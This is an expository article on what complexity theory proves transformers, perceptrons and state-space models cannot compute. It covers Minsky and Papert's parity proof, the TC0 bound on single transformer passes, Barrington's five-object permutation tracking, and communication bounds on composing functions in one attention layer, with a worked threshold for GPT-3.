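# What complexity theory proves neural networks cannot compute, and whether those proofs explain their failures

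## What does it mean to prove that a neural network cannot compute something?

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a machine needs to solve them, such as time, memory, or the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Researchers use it to prove that no neural network of a given kind and size computes a particular function correctly on every input. This kind of theorem is an impossibility result, or bound. Some papers call it an upper bound on the network's power, and others call the same result a lower bound on the resources the function requires. Most recent bounds concern the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and writers often cite them when a model miscounts or loses track of a long series of moves. Whether a bound explains the mistake depends on what the theorem covers, and on facts about the model and the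 task that must be established separately.

### The transformer as a budget

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers that encodes the token and its position, then passes the sequence of vectors through L layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. In the attention part, the layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i for every position i. To compute the output for position i, it scores each position j by the dot product q_i · k_j (scaled by a constant), turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values v_j. A layer runs H of these mechanisms, called attention heads, in parallel. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, so only attention moves information between positions. In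 models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

Theorists treat these quantities as limited resources. Depth is the number of layers, and precision, p, is the number of bits used to store each intermediate number. Width usually means d, though *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses the word for the product H·d·p, which is roughly the number of bits that attention can deliver to one position in one layer. The input length n is not one of these limited resources. The same weights run on ten tokens or a hundred thousand, and most of the theorems rely on the number of layers staying the same however long the input gets.

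A single pass is one run of the network over its input, producing one new token. Most current language models also use chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate tokens, appends them to the input and runs again before answering. Each intermediate token adds another full pass, so a bound on what a single pass can compute does not carry over to chain of thought.

### Every length, or a finite list

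A large enough neural network can store any finite table of inputs and outputs, so no finite list of cases is beyond neural networks in general. For example, the function PARITY decides whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Its table has four rows for strings of two bits and about a million for strings of twenty. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out that fixing a maximum length makes every set of strings finite and removes the differences between many of the classes that the theory is meant to distinguish. Theorists therefore usually ask about one rule for all input lengths, and keep the network's depth fixed as the length grows. The alternative is to fix the network's dimensions and calculate how large the input must be before they are too small.

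Results for all lengths are asymptotic, meaning that they hold beyond some length, which the proof often doesn't state. A bound's threshold size is the point at which it begins to apply to a network with given dimensions. Bounds are also usually worst-case results, so a network that gets one string in a billion wrong does not compute the function, even if no user would ever type that string.

Strobl and colleagues give two reasons why theorems about unbounded strings are relevant to real models, even though every real model has a maximum input length. The first is that the maximum keeps growing. The second is that some of the theoretical limits seem to show up at modest lengths, and they cite an experiment in which transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a network can fail to learn a function for reasons unrelated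 to the theoretical limit.

A function is within a network's expressivity if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if training finds such a setting from a feasible amount of data and computation. Most bounds concern expressivity. A proof that no setting of the weights computes a function also rules out learning it, since no training procedure can find weights that do not exist. A proof that such weights exist shows much less about learning, because a theorist has often built them by hand and training may never get close to them.

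### The classes

Theorists describe how hard a function is by placing it in a class of problems that some idealised machine can solve. For transformers, the natural machine is the Boolean circuit, a wiring diagram of logic gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures the time the circuit takes if all gates work in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem defined on inputs of all lengths needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In the table, "polynomial" means at most n raised to some constant power.

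| Class | Machine | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Check that brackets match, when the nesting never exceeds a fixed depth |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates, which count their inputs | PARITY; MAJORITY (are more than half the bits 1?); sorting; integer multiplication |
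| NC1 | Circuits with two-input gates, polynomial size and depth proportional to log n | Permutation tracking: compose a sequence of rearrangements of five items and report the result |
| L | A computer with working memory proportional to log n | Decide whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected |
| NL | The same memory, but the machine may guess, and one lucky series of guesses is enough | The same question when the links are one-way |
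| P | A computer that runs in polynomial time | Given a context-free grammar and a string, decide whether the grammar generates the string |
| NP | A computer that checks a proposed solution in polynomial time | Decide whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true |

Each class contains the one above it, but only the first class has been proved strictly smaller than the next. In the early 1980s Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed that constant-depth circuits without counting gates need more than polynomial size to compute PARITY. Nobody has separated TC0, or any larger class in the table, from the next one. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC0 equals P. Most theorists believe that all the classes differ and that each example in the table lies outside the class in the row above. This is unproven for permutation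 tracking and every example below it, so any bound that relies on it in those cases is conditional.

The chain also needs a condition called uniformity, which requires one simple procedure to generate the circuits for all lengths. Without it, circuits can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, a string of n ones can stand for the question of whether program n ever halts. No algorithm answers this question for every n. But for each n the answer is either yes or no, and a trivial circuit can have that answer wired in. Together these circuits form a constant-depth family that solves the problem, although no procedure could write the family down. Strobl and colleagues state the general result that circuits without uniformity can recognise every set of strings built from a single symbol, including undecidable sets.

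### Four ways to prove a bound

To prove a circuit bound, a theorist shows that a family of shallow circuits can simulate the network. The network therefore cannot compute any function outside that family's circuit class. The best-known theorem of this type places a single pass of a transformer inside TC0.

Communication bounds count the bits a network must move between parts of its input, regardless of how hard the calculation is. The proof divides the input between two or more parties and limits how much information the attention heads can carry between them. If the function requires more than that, the network errs on some input. These proofs tend to give explicit inequalities in the sizes of the network and the problem. For example, one attention layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is large enough relative to the number of heads H, the embedding dimension d and the numerical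 precision p.

A third approach uses running time. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so the time a pass takes grows roughly with the square of n. Some problems are conjectured to need more time than that, whatever the algorithm. If the conjecture about a problem is right, a single pass cannot solve it. Such results are conditional running-time bounds, since they too depend on an unproven assumption.

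Undecidability is the least specific kind of limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program halts. This applies to a language model running on a computer, with or without chain of thought, because the model is an algorithm. It applies equally to any other program, so it cannot by itself explain why a transformer fails where another program succeeds.

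### Perceptrons, 1969

The most famous bound on neural networks predates the transformer by almost half a century. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learns to classify images by weighing evidence. A decade later, Minsky and Papert (1969) set out in *Perceptrons* to establish what such machines can and cannot do.

Minsky and Papert's perceptron computes a set of yes-or-no features of the input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are unrestricted, a perceptron can compute any yes-or-no function, because one of the features can be that function. Minsky and Papert mainly restricted the perceptron's order, which is the largest number of input points that any one feature depends on. They proved that a perceptron that computes parity on n bits must have order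 n, which means at least one feature must depend on the whole input.

The proof, which Minsky and Papert (1967) had already given in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, is short enough to follow in full:

1. Any feature of k bits is a weighted sum of simpler features called masks, each of which is 1 exactly when all the bits in some set of at most k are 1. So it is enough to consider masks.
2. Parity does not change when the bits trade places. Take a set of weights that works, and average it over every possible reordering of the input. The averaged weights still work, because a sum of positive numbers is positive and a sum of negative numbers is negative. Now all masks of size j share one weight, a_j.
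3. If m of the input bits are 1, the number of masks of size j that are switched on is "m choose j", which is a polynomial of degree j in m. The perceptron's total is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
4. As m goes from 0 to n, the answer has to flip from no to yes to no, n times in all. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times. Hence k is at least n.

With two bits, parity is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function, which equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. In terms of m, this is 2m − m², which gives 0, 1, 0 for m = 0, 1, 2. The product term is necessary, and this is the often-quoted fact that a single layer cannot compute XOR.

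The theorem is unconditional and quantitative. Minsky and Papert also considered perceptrons that may use masks of every size. Some weights then do compute parity, but they are impractically large. Separating odd from even with a margin of 2 requires the weight on a mask of j bits to exceed 2ʲ, which is over a million for twenty bits. They estimated that, for n-bit inputs, a learning machine would have to see the all-ones pattern at least 2ⁿ times to build up the largest weight. Storing the weights would take more memory than listing all the even strings. The paper that introduced expressivity to the subject thus also introduced precision and learnability.

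A perceptron of order 3 can compute whether a figure is convex, but no fixed order is enough to compute whether a figure is in one piece. Minsky and Papert report that on a 100 by 100 grid, the second task needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

What the wider field took from the book was something else. Looking back two decades later, Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read it as a proof that the neural-network approach to the mind was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". The theorem is about features that each see a limited number of points. Add a layer of units that see everything and the obstacle disappears. The 1967 paper contains a formula for any function of the number of ones, and for parity it comes out as

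[m ≥ 1] − [m ≥ 2] + [m ≥ 3] − … ± [m ≥ n],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. Each bracket is an ordinary threshold unit that gives every input bit a weight of one. So n such units, and one output unit to combine them, compute parity with no large weights between units at all. Minsky and Papert knew machines of this shape and had a name for them, Gamba perceptrons.

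In the 1960s the field had no good way to train a network with such a middle layer, a problem Rosenblatt had listed as unsolved in 1962. According to the university lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the pair understood that extra layers could overcome many of the limits they had proved, but doubted that anyone could train them. The public and the funding agencies then failed to separate the theorem about what one layer can compute from the hunch about whether several layers could be trained.

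Papert blames the culture of artificial intelligence, in which researchers wanted verdicts on mechanisms and had little interest in which tasks suit which machine. He is not a neutral witness. He concedes that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that the book misled readers by suggesting that one-layer machines were what mattered most. By the time he wrote, others had trained a network with a middle layer to compute XOR in 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle, and Papert thought the interesting question was why it took so many. He also still expected such networks to scale very badly, but he had no theorem to support this prediction, and it has held up poorly.

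### From a theorem to an explanation

The claim that a model got something wrong because of a bound rests on five premises, any one of which can be false even when the other four are true.

1. *The theorem is true.* For a conditional bound this includes the conjecture. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, permutation tracking would no longer be out of bounds for a single pass, and every explanation that relied on the difference would go with it.

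2. *The model meets the theorem's assumptions.* The popular reading of *Perceptrons* broke down here, since networks with a middle layer were never covered. There are modern cases. Several theorems assume hard attention, in which a head looks only at the single highest-scoring position, and transformers of that kind cannot compute MAJORITY. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers with ordinary attention on it. They learned the task and went on to solve strings longer than any in training.

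3. *The task is the one in the theorem.* The hardness of permutation tracking sets in at five items. With three cups under a conjuror's hands, or four, the problem is in TC0. Everyday questions may also match a formal problem only loosely: Strobl and colleagues compare composed permutations to phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", but in real families two people can have the same child, and then the relation is not a permutation.

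4. *The instances exceed the threshold size.* A purely asymptotic theorem gives no figure, so someone has to extract one from the proof, and it may turn out to be far above anything the model was asked. Below it, a network of the same dimensions might get every case right.

5. *No other cause would produce the failure sooner.* A model can run into trouble with its training data, its optimiser or the way it splits words into tokens long before it reaches the limit that the theorem describes.

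The last of the five is the easiest to forget, because when a bound correctly predicts that a task is hard, the bound seems confirmed. PARITY is the standard example. It lies outside AC0, so theories that assume hard attention imply that transformers cannot compute it, and transformers do perform badly on it. But Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could not fit even the PARITY examples they were trained on, which suggests that the difficulty is in the optimisation. PARITY is also inside TC0, so the circuit bound for ordinary attention does not rule it out. On this evidence, the hard-attention theories predicted the failure correctly but gave the wrong reason for it. A failure's operative constraint is the limit that actually causes it, and you can recognise it because relaxing it makes the failure disappear or move. If optimisation is what stops a transformer from learning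 PARITY, a better training method should help without any change to the architecture.

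## Why can a transformer's single pass do no more than a shallow circuit?

The best-known circuit bound on transformers limits how many steps a single pass can take in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a TC0 circuit family can reproduce the single pass of any transformer if the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and the network stores each vector in at most c·log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. Twenty bits are enough to record the position of any token but far too few to hold a copy of the input, so no single vector can hold the whole text for the feed-forward network to process.

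### Building the circuit

Most of the proof consists of lookup tables. A function that reads only c·log n bits has 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs, which is polynomial in n. A polynomial-size circuit can therefore have a separate AND gate for each possible input that outputs 1 only for that input. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that should make that bit 1. With a layer of NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth three, however complicated the function is. For n = 1,000, a function of two ten-bit numbers takes about a million AND gates.

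Nearly everything in a transformer layer reads only a few short vectors, so the circuit can treat it this way:

1. *Embedding.* A table turns each token and its position into a vector. Depth 3.
2. *Dot products and exponentials.* The score exp(q_i · k_j) depends only on the vectors at positions i and j. The circuit has one table for each of the n² pairs, all working side by side. Depth 3.
3. *The softmax sum.* For each position i, the circuit adds up the n scores to get a total Z_i. This depends on the entire input, so a table would be far too big. Call the depth s.
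4. *Division.* A table divides each score by Z_i and multiplies the value v_j by the result. Depth 3.
5. *The weighted average.* The circuit adds up n of these products. Depth s again.
6. *The feed-forward part.* A table takes the outputs of the H heads and the position's old vector, and returns the new vector. Depth 3.

The circuit uses threshold gates to compute the two sums. Each term is a floating-point number m·2^e, where m and e are short integers. Since e has so few bits, its size is at most polynomial in n, and the circuit can write each term out in full as an integer with polynomially many digits. It then counts the ones in each binary column, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of steps however long the column is. The counts turn a list of N numbers into a list of about log N numbers with the same total. A second round leaves so few numbers that lookup tables can finish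 the addition, and the circuit rounds the total back to a short floating-point number. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that averaging makes the difference between AC0 and TC0 here, because a head that copies a single position needs only AND, OR and NOT gates.

Adding up the depths gives 3 + (9 + 2s)·L. If s were 10, a network of 100 layers would become a circuit of depth 2,903, whether the input had ten tokens or ten million. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that this circuit family is uniform.

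This proof looks up exponentials in a table, which only works because the numbers are short. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) allows polynomially many bits per number, so the circuit has to calculate the exponentials instead. To compute exp x, it writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is an integer and r lies between 0 and ln 2. Then exp x = 2^k · exp r. Multiplying by 2^k only shifts the binary point, and exp r is approximated by the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, cut off after a number of terms proportional to the number of bits wanted. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the powers, sums and quotients involved, by a 2002 theorem about multiplying n numbers at once. Rounding errors also stay small, because if every score and every exponential is off by at most some small δ, each attention weight is off by at most 16δ. A transformer therefore stays in TC⁰ even with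 far more precision than is practical.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Circuit depth measures parallel running time, so the theorem describes a property that the transformer's designers wanted. During training, a transformer computes its predictions for every position of a text at the same time, which keeps thousands of processors busy. It can do this because no position's computation in a layer depends on another position's result from that layer. A classical recurrent neural network reads one token, updates its internal state, and only then reads the next, so a text of n tokens takes n steps.

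Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer will have similar limits, an idea they called the "parallelism tradeoff". This is nearly true by definition, since a network that always finishes in a fixed number of simple parallel steps is a constant-depth circuit. If training at massive scale depends on this much parallelism, then scaling up cannot remove the limits. Whether it does is an engineering question, and newer recurrent designs have weakened the case that it does. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, without evidence, that the restriction might help a network learn, because a network limited to shallow functions has fewer wrong ones to choose from.

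### Keeping track of five objects

Five cups hold five balls, with ball 1 in cup 1 and so on. If you swap the contents of cups 1 and 3, then of cups 3 and 5, then of cups 4 and 2, ball 5 ends up in cup 3. If you do the first two swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in cup 1. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use swaps like these as their basic example of tracking the state of a world, and compare them with a light switch. To know whether the light is on, you only need to count the flips, which threshold gates can do. Counting how often each swap occurred does not tell you where ball 5 is, because the order matters.

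You can still save time by working in parallel. If you combine the first move with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, each pair becomes a single rearrangement. Repeating this on the results reduces a thousand moves to one in ten rounds. Each combination is a small fixed calculation, so tracking n moves takes a number of steps proportional to log n, which places permutation tracking in NC1. For transformers, the important question is whether a fixed number of steps would be enough.

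A theorem from the 1980s shows that this task is NC1-complete, meaning it is as hard as anything in NC1. In *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem*, Barrington (2019) recounts that as a doctoral student he hoped to prove that a simple kind of program could not compute even MAJORITY in a reasonable number of steps. These programs turned out to be able to evaluate every NC1 circuit.

The program is a list of instructions. Each instruction names one input bit and two permutations of five objects, one to apply if the bit is 1 and the other if it is 0. Barrington's method turns any circuit of depth k with two-input gates into a list of at most 4^k instructions. The list leaves every object in place if the circuit outputs 0 and moves all five in a single cycle if it outputs 1, so tracking the objects gives the circuit's answer. Circuits in NC1 have depth c·log₂ n for some constant c, so the list has at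 most 4^(c·log₂ n) = n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n.

The list is built up from single input bits, each of which needs only one instruction. If the bit is 1, the instruction applies the cycle (1 2 3 4 5), which moves the object in cup 1 to cup 2, the one in cup 2 to cup 3, and so on, with the object in cup 5 moving to cup 1. If the bit is 0, it does nothing. Any other five-cycle would also work, because renaming the cups turns one into another. *Barrington's Theorem* (Viola and Zhou, 2009) shows that the renaming fits into the first and last instructions, so the list gets no longer. A NOT gate doesn't lengthen the list either. Applying the reverse cycle as part of the last instruction turns "cycle" into "nothing" and "nothing" into "reverse cycle".

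For an AND gate, take a list that performs the cycle a = (1 2 3 4 5) when the first condition is true, and another that performs b = (1 3 5 4 2) when the second is true. Run the first list, then the second, then a version of the first that performs a backwards, then a version of the second that performs b backwards. If the first condition is false, only b and its reverse remain, and they cancel. If the second is false, a and its reverse cancel. If both are true, the objects move like this:

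| Starts in cup | After a | After b | After a reversed | After b reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The overall effect is the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. Since this is again a five-cycle, the combined list can be used to build the list for the next gate up. OR can be built from NOT and AND. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times longer, so k levels give a length of at most 4^k.

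The trick works only because the order in which permutations are applied matters. If a and b were turns of a dial, then applying a, b, a reversed and b reversed would always cancel out. With four objects, the permutations need not cancel at first, but they always do by the third level of nested gates, whichever ones you choose. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the nesting can continue indefinitely without this happening. Barrington notes that some other method might conceivably work with four.

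If a single transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could track five objects through lists of any length, some TC0 circuit family could do the same. Given Barrington's lists, that family would solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, and if they do, no such transformer exists. The argument does not rule out a transformer that succeeds at a particular length, or a series of networks that gain layers as the inputs grow.

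Some familiar tasks include the five-object problem as a special case. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show this for chess with a black rook and four black queens on the back rank. A fixed series of twelve moves, six of them White moving a piece back and forth, makes two of the five pieces change places. Determining whether the rook is back in its corner is then equivalent to determining where one ball is. But the proof depends on a notation that gives only the squares a piece leaves and enters. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. The input format also matters for stories about people trading objects, where one published format is NC1-complete and another isn't. So it is risky to say that chess or following a story is beyond a single pass without saying how the input is written.

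### Above and below the ceiling

Graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected, lies outside TC0 under a different assumption, that TC0 differs from L. The problem is complete for L, so a transformer that solved it at every size would make TC0 equal to L. Circuit evaluation, the problem of computing a Boolean circuit's output from its description and input bits, is harder still. It is complete for P, so a transformer that always got it right would make TC0 equal to P. Because the classes are nested, if TC0 differs from NC1 then it also differs from L and from P, but the reverse does not follow. The bound on circuit evaluation therefore needs the weakest assumption of the three, and the bound on permutation tracking needs the strongest.

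A small change can turn a problem in TC0 into one believed to lie outside it. Merrill and Sabharwal built transformers by hand that evaluate any threshold circuit written in the prompt, provided its depth is fixed in advance, using two layers per level of gates. This construction doesn't work when the circuits in the prompt may be arbitrarily deep. Chiang gives another example, with formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Checking that the brackets match is in TC0, while deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete.

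The proof that a transformer cannot compute the permanent in a single pass doesn't depend on any conjecture. The permanent of a table of zeros and ones is the number of ways to pair each row with a different column so that every pair meets at a 1. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) tightened the uniformity condition in the simulation, and circuits under the tighter condition were already known to be unable to compute the permanent.

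| Status | Problems, for inputs of every length |
|---|---|
| Inside TC0 | Parity; majority; sorting; adding or multiplying n integers; integer division; matching brackets; tracking permutations of up to four objects; evaluating circuits of a fixed depth |
| Outside if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Tracking permutations of five or more objects; finding the truth value of a Boolean formula; finding the chess position after moves written as pairs of squares |
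| Outside if TC0 ≠ L | Deciding whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected |
| Outside if TC0 ≠ P | Evaluating circuits of any depth; deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string |
| Outside if TC0 ≠ NP | Deciding whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true |
| Outside, with no conjecture | Computing the permanent |

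The first row includes many of the tasks that people complain language models get wrong, such as long multiplication, counting the letters in a word and sorting a list. These tasks are all in TC0, so this theorem does not explain the failures. Some of the problems in that row are among the hardest in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the yes-or-no answer of any transformer the theorem covers always equals one binary digit of a quotient a/b, where simple rules compute the integers a and b from the input.

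The first row gives only an upper bound on what transformers can do. Every transformer of the stated kind has an equivalent TC0 circuit family, but a TC0 circuit family may have no equivalent transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many do not. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers whose precision is fixed instead of growing with log n are confined to AC0, so no single one computes parity or majority at every input length. Transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the input, but no network with a fixed set of weights meets that condition. The power of such a network lies somewhere below the upper bound, and nobody has found a simple description of it.

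### Networks that carry a state

State-space models looked like a way round the tradeoff. S4 and Mamba, two well-known designs of this type, read a text in order and carry along a state vector h, which each token updates:

h_i = A_i·h_{i−1} + B_i·x_i

Here x_i is the token's vector, and A_i and B_i are matrices. Because the update is linear, you can multiply it out:

h_i = the sum over all j ≤ i of A_i·A_{i−1}⋯A_{j+1}·B_j·x_j

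The terms can now be computed in parallel, which is why these models train quickly. Merrill and colleagues showed that whether TC0 circuits can simulate such a model depends on the product of its A matrices. In S4 the matrices are all the same, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba they are diagonal, so the product splits into ordinary products of numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both. If TC0 ≠ NC1, these models, like transformers, cannot track five balls at every length, although they seem to keep track of a state.

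A model can exceed this limit by using a wider range of matrices. Every permutation can be written as a matrix, so a model that picks a suitable A_i for each token can multiply permutations directly. DeltaNet, a newer linear design, uses matrices of the form I − β·k·kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the number β and the vector k depend on the token. With β = 2 and k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, this matrix swaps the first and third entries of the state and leaves the others unchanged.

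Classical recurrent networks avoid this limit in a different way, by applying a nonlinear function at every step, h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i). There is no general way to combine these steps in parallel, so the chain of dependent steps is as long as the input. A single layer can apply each permutation as it arrives and store the result.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much circuit depth each way past this limit requires. With two-input gates, a transformer needs depth proportional to log n, where n is the input length. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20. A nonlinear recurrent network with logarithmic precision probably needs the square of that, 256 to 400, which is a serious handicap in training, but it can solve a version of graph reachability that is complete for L. *M²RNN* (2026) uses a nonlinear recurrence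 in a language model despite this handicap, and cites tasks like chess and running programs as the reason. DeltaNet and its relatives get beyond TC0 with only about three times the transformer's depth at these lengths.

The parallelism tradeoff is much less severe than it seemed in 2022. Training in parallel limits what a network can compute in sequence, but transformers fall well short of that limit, and designers can restore permutation tracking with little loss of speed. The recurrent networks that do this have weaker memory, however. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that their recurrent state has a fixed size, so they struggle to copy or recall earlier parts of a long text, which a transformer can look up.

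## At what input size does a bound start to apply?

The circuit bound on permutation tracking does not specify the input length at which a transformer fails. If TC0 differs from NC1, any transformer the theorem covers must fail on some list of moves, but that list could have a hundred moves or more than all the world's computers could store. The method of combining moves in pairs suggests that the list would be long. This method needs one round for each doubling of the list's length, so if each round took two layers, a 96-layer network could combine 2^48 moves, or about 280 trillion.

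Communication bounds are more useful here because they include a formula for the input size at which they start to apply. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a much-cited bound about questions that combine two facts.

### Composing two functions in one layer

Suppose a prompt names the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each mother, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g is the first list and f the second, the answer is f(g(John)), the composition of the two functions. Peng and colleagues consider a single attention layer that has to produce this answer at the position of the word "John". As before, H is the number of heads and p the precision in bits, but in this section d is the head dimension, the number of values that each head outputs, which is smaller than the length of the full vector at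 a position. With logarithms to base 2, the theorem has two parts:

- If n log n > H(d+1)p, the layer answers some prompt wrongly.
- If the functions are random and R = n log n − H(d+1)p is positive, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n).

The proof treats the layer as a game for three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to compute f(g(x)). All three know x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.

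1. *What Faye must send.* Grace's message may be as long as she likes, so she can simply send g(x). Xavier now needs the value of f at a point that Faye doesn't know. There are n^n possible functions f, and it takes n log n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye's message is shorter than that, at least two different functions produce the same message. They differ at some item z, and if g(x) happens to be z, Xavier cannot know which answer is right. With four items, for example, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions, which takes 8 bits, and a 7-bit message has only 128 versions.
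2. *What a head computes.* The output of a head at the position of x is a weighted average, which splits into (F + G + X)/(F′ + G′ + X′). Here F is the sum of exp(score) times value over the tokens that describe f, and F′ is the sum of exp(score) alone. The other letters are the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye can compute F and F′ by herself, because the scores depend only on her tokens and on x.
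3. *The count.* F consists of d numbers and F′ is a single number, so Faye sends (d+1)p bits for each head and H(d+1)p bits in total. Xavier adds the sums together, divides, and runs the feed-forward network. If the layer always composed correctly, the three would win the game with H(d+1)p bits from Faye. By step 1 this is impossible when H(d+1)p is less than n log n.

For the error rate, Peng and colleagues take f at random. A message that is R bits too short contains, on average over the n values of f, at most log n − R/n bits about each value. So Xavier is still missing at least R/n bits about the value he needs. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to mistakes, says that his error rate δ satisfies

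h(δ) + δ log n ≥ R/n,

where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ, and is never more than one bit. Peng and colleagues simplify this to δ ≥ R/(3n log n).

### The threshold for a layer of GPT-3

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 heads per layer with a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits per number, H(d+1)p is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The quantity n log n passes this at about 14,350 items.

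| Items n | Bits needed, n log n | Guaranteed error, R/(3n log n) | Guaranteed error, from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | none | none |
| 14,350 | 198,156 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 20,000 | 285,754 | 10% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 29% | 84% |

The theorem's formula can never guarantee an error rate above one third, because R is always less than n log n. This limit comes from the simplification, and solving Fano's inequality directly gives the higher figures in the last column. Those figures can't be improved much. At 20,000 items, Faye's message can hold 13,868 complete values of f. If she sent these and Xavier guessed the rest, he would be wrong at most 31% of the time.

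No prompt that GPT-3 accepts could reach the threshold, even if the model had only one layer. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a full prompt contains at most about 32,000 bits. The heads in one layer can together carry all of those bits to a single position. Later models accept prompts long enough to reach the threshold, but they also have many layers.

The threshold is also higher when f is more predictable. If f assigns each person one of 50 countries, Faye needs only n log 50 bits, and the threshold for the same layer rises to about 35,000 people. If Xavier knows that every mother is a doctor, Faye doesn't need to send anything.

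### Failures far below the threshold

Peng and colleagues looked for root causes of hallucination, the tendency of language models to give answers that conflict with their prompt or training data. In an appendix, they show six short prompts that most of the models they tried (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) got wrong in or before January 2024. One prompt says that Jan's birthday is one year after Nancy's and that Nancy is seven years older than John, then asks for the age difference between Jan and John. GPT-4 and Bard answered eight years, but the correct answer is six.

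Each of these prompts mentions three or four people. A function on four items takes 8 bits to describe, and a layer of GPT-3's size, using 16-bit numbers, can deliver almost 25,000 times as many bits. The theorem also covers only one layer and no written steps, while the models had many layers and Peng and colleagues let them reason step by step. A separate theorem in the same paper, on how many written steps a long chain of functions needs, doesn't apply to such small cases either. For two of the six questions, the correct answer is that the prompt doesn't give enough information, so they test whether a model notices this, not whether it can compose functions.

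Peng and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the examples anecdotal, say that the argument fails for multiple layers, and describe complexity results of this kind as "mere warnings". But they also write that the theorem applies once the domain is larger than the dimension parameters, which they put in the hundreds. The threshold is much higher than that, because it depends on the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision.

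One of their caveats suggests that the true limit of a single layer is lower than the formula implies. The proof lets Faye and Grace use the best possible encoding, whereas a real attention head only adds up values weighted by exponentials, which is a poor way to pack a list into a few numbers. So a real layer may well fail at far fewer than 14,350 items. Proving that it must would require a different theorem about this restricted kind of message, which Peng and colleagues list as an open problem.

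*Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to state-space models. In such a model, Faye's whole text affects the state through one matrix and one vector, so she sends d² + d numbers of p bits each. Composition becomes impossible for one layer when n log n exceeds (d² + d)p. For a state of 128 numbers at 16 bits, that happens at about 18,600 items. Zubić and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and Jamba, a hybrid of a transformer and a state-space model, on small puzzles, and concluded that the failures corroborate the theory. But their composition theorem covers only one layer. They do not prove that the limit persists in deeper models, and offer only a conjecture about longer chains of functions.

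### The same proof forbids plain lookups

Grace hardly matters in the proof, because she can send g(x) for free. Peng and colleagues point out in their Remark 3 that the step the layer cannot do is evaluating f. Suppose a prompt lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?". If the answer has to appear at the last token, the same count applies, and a layer of GPT-3's size must make mistakes once the list has more than about 14,350 names. The last token's query is the same whoever the question is about, so the heads would have to retrieve the entire list.

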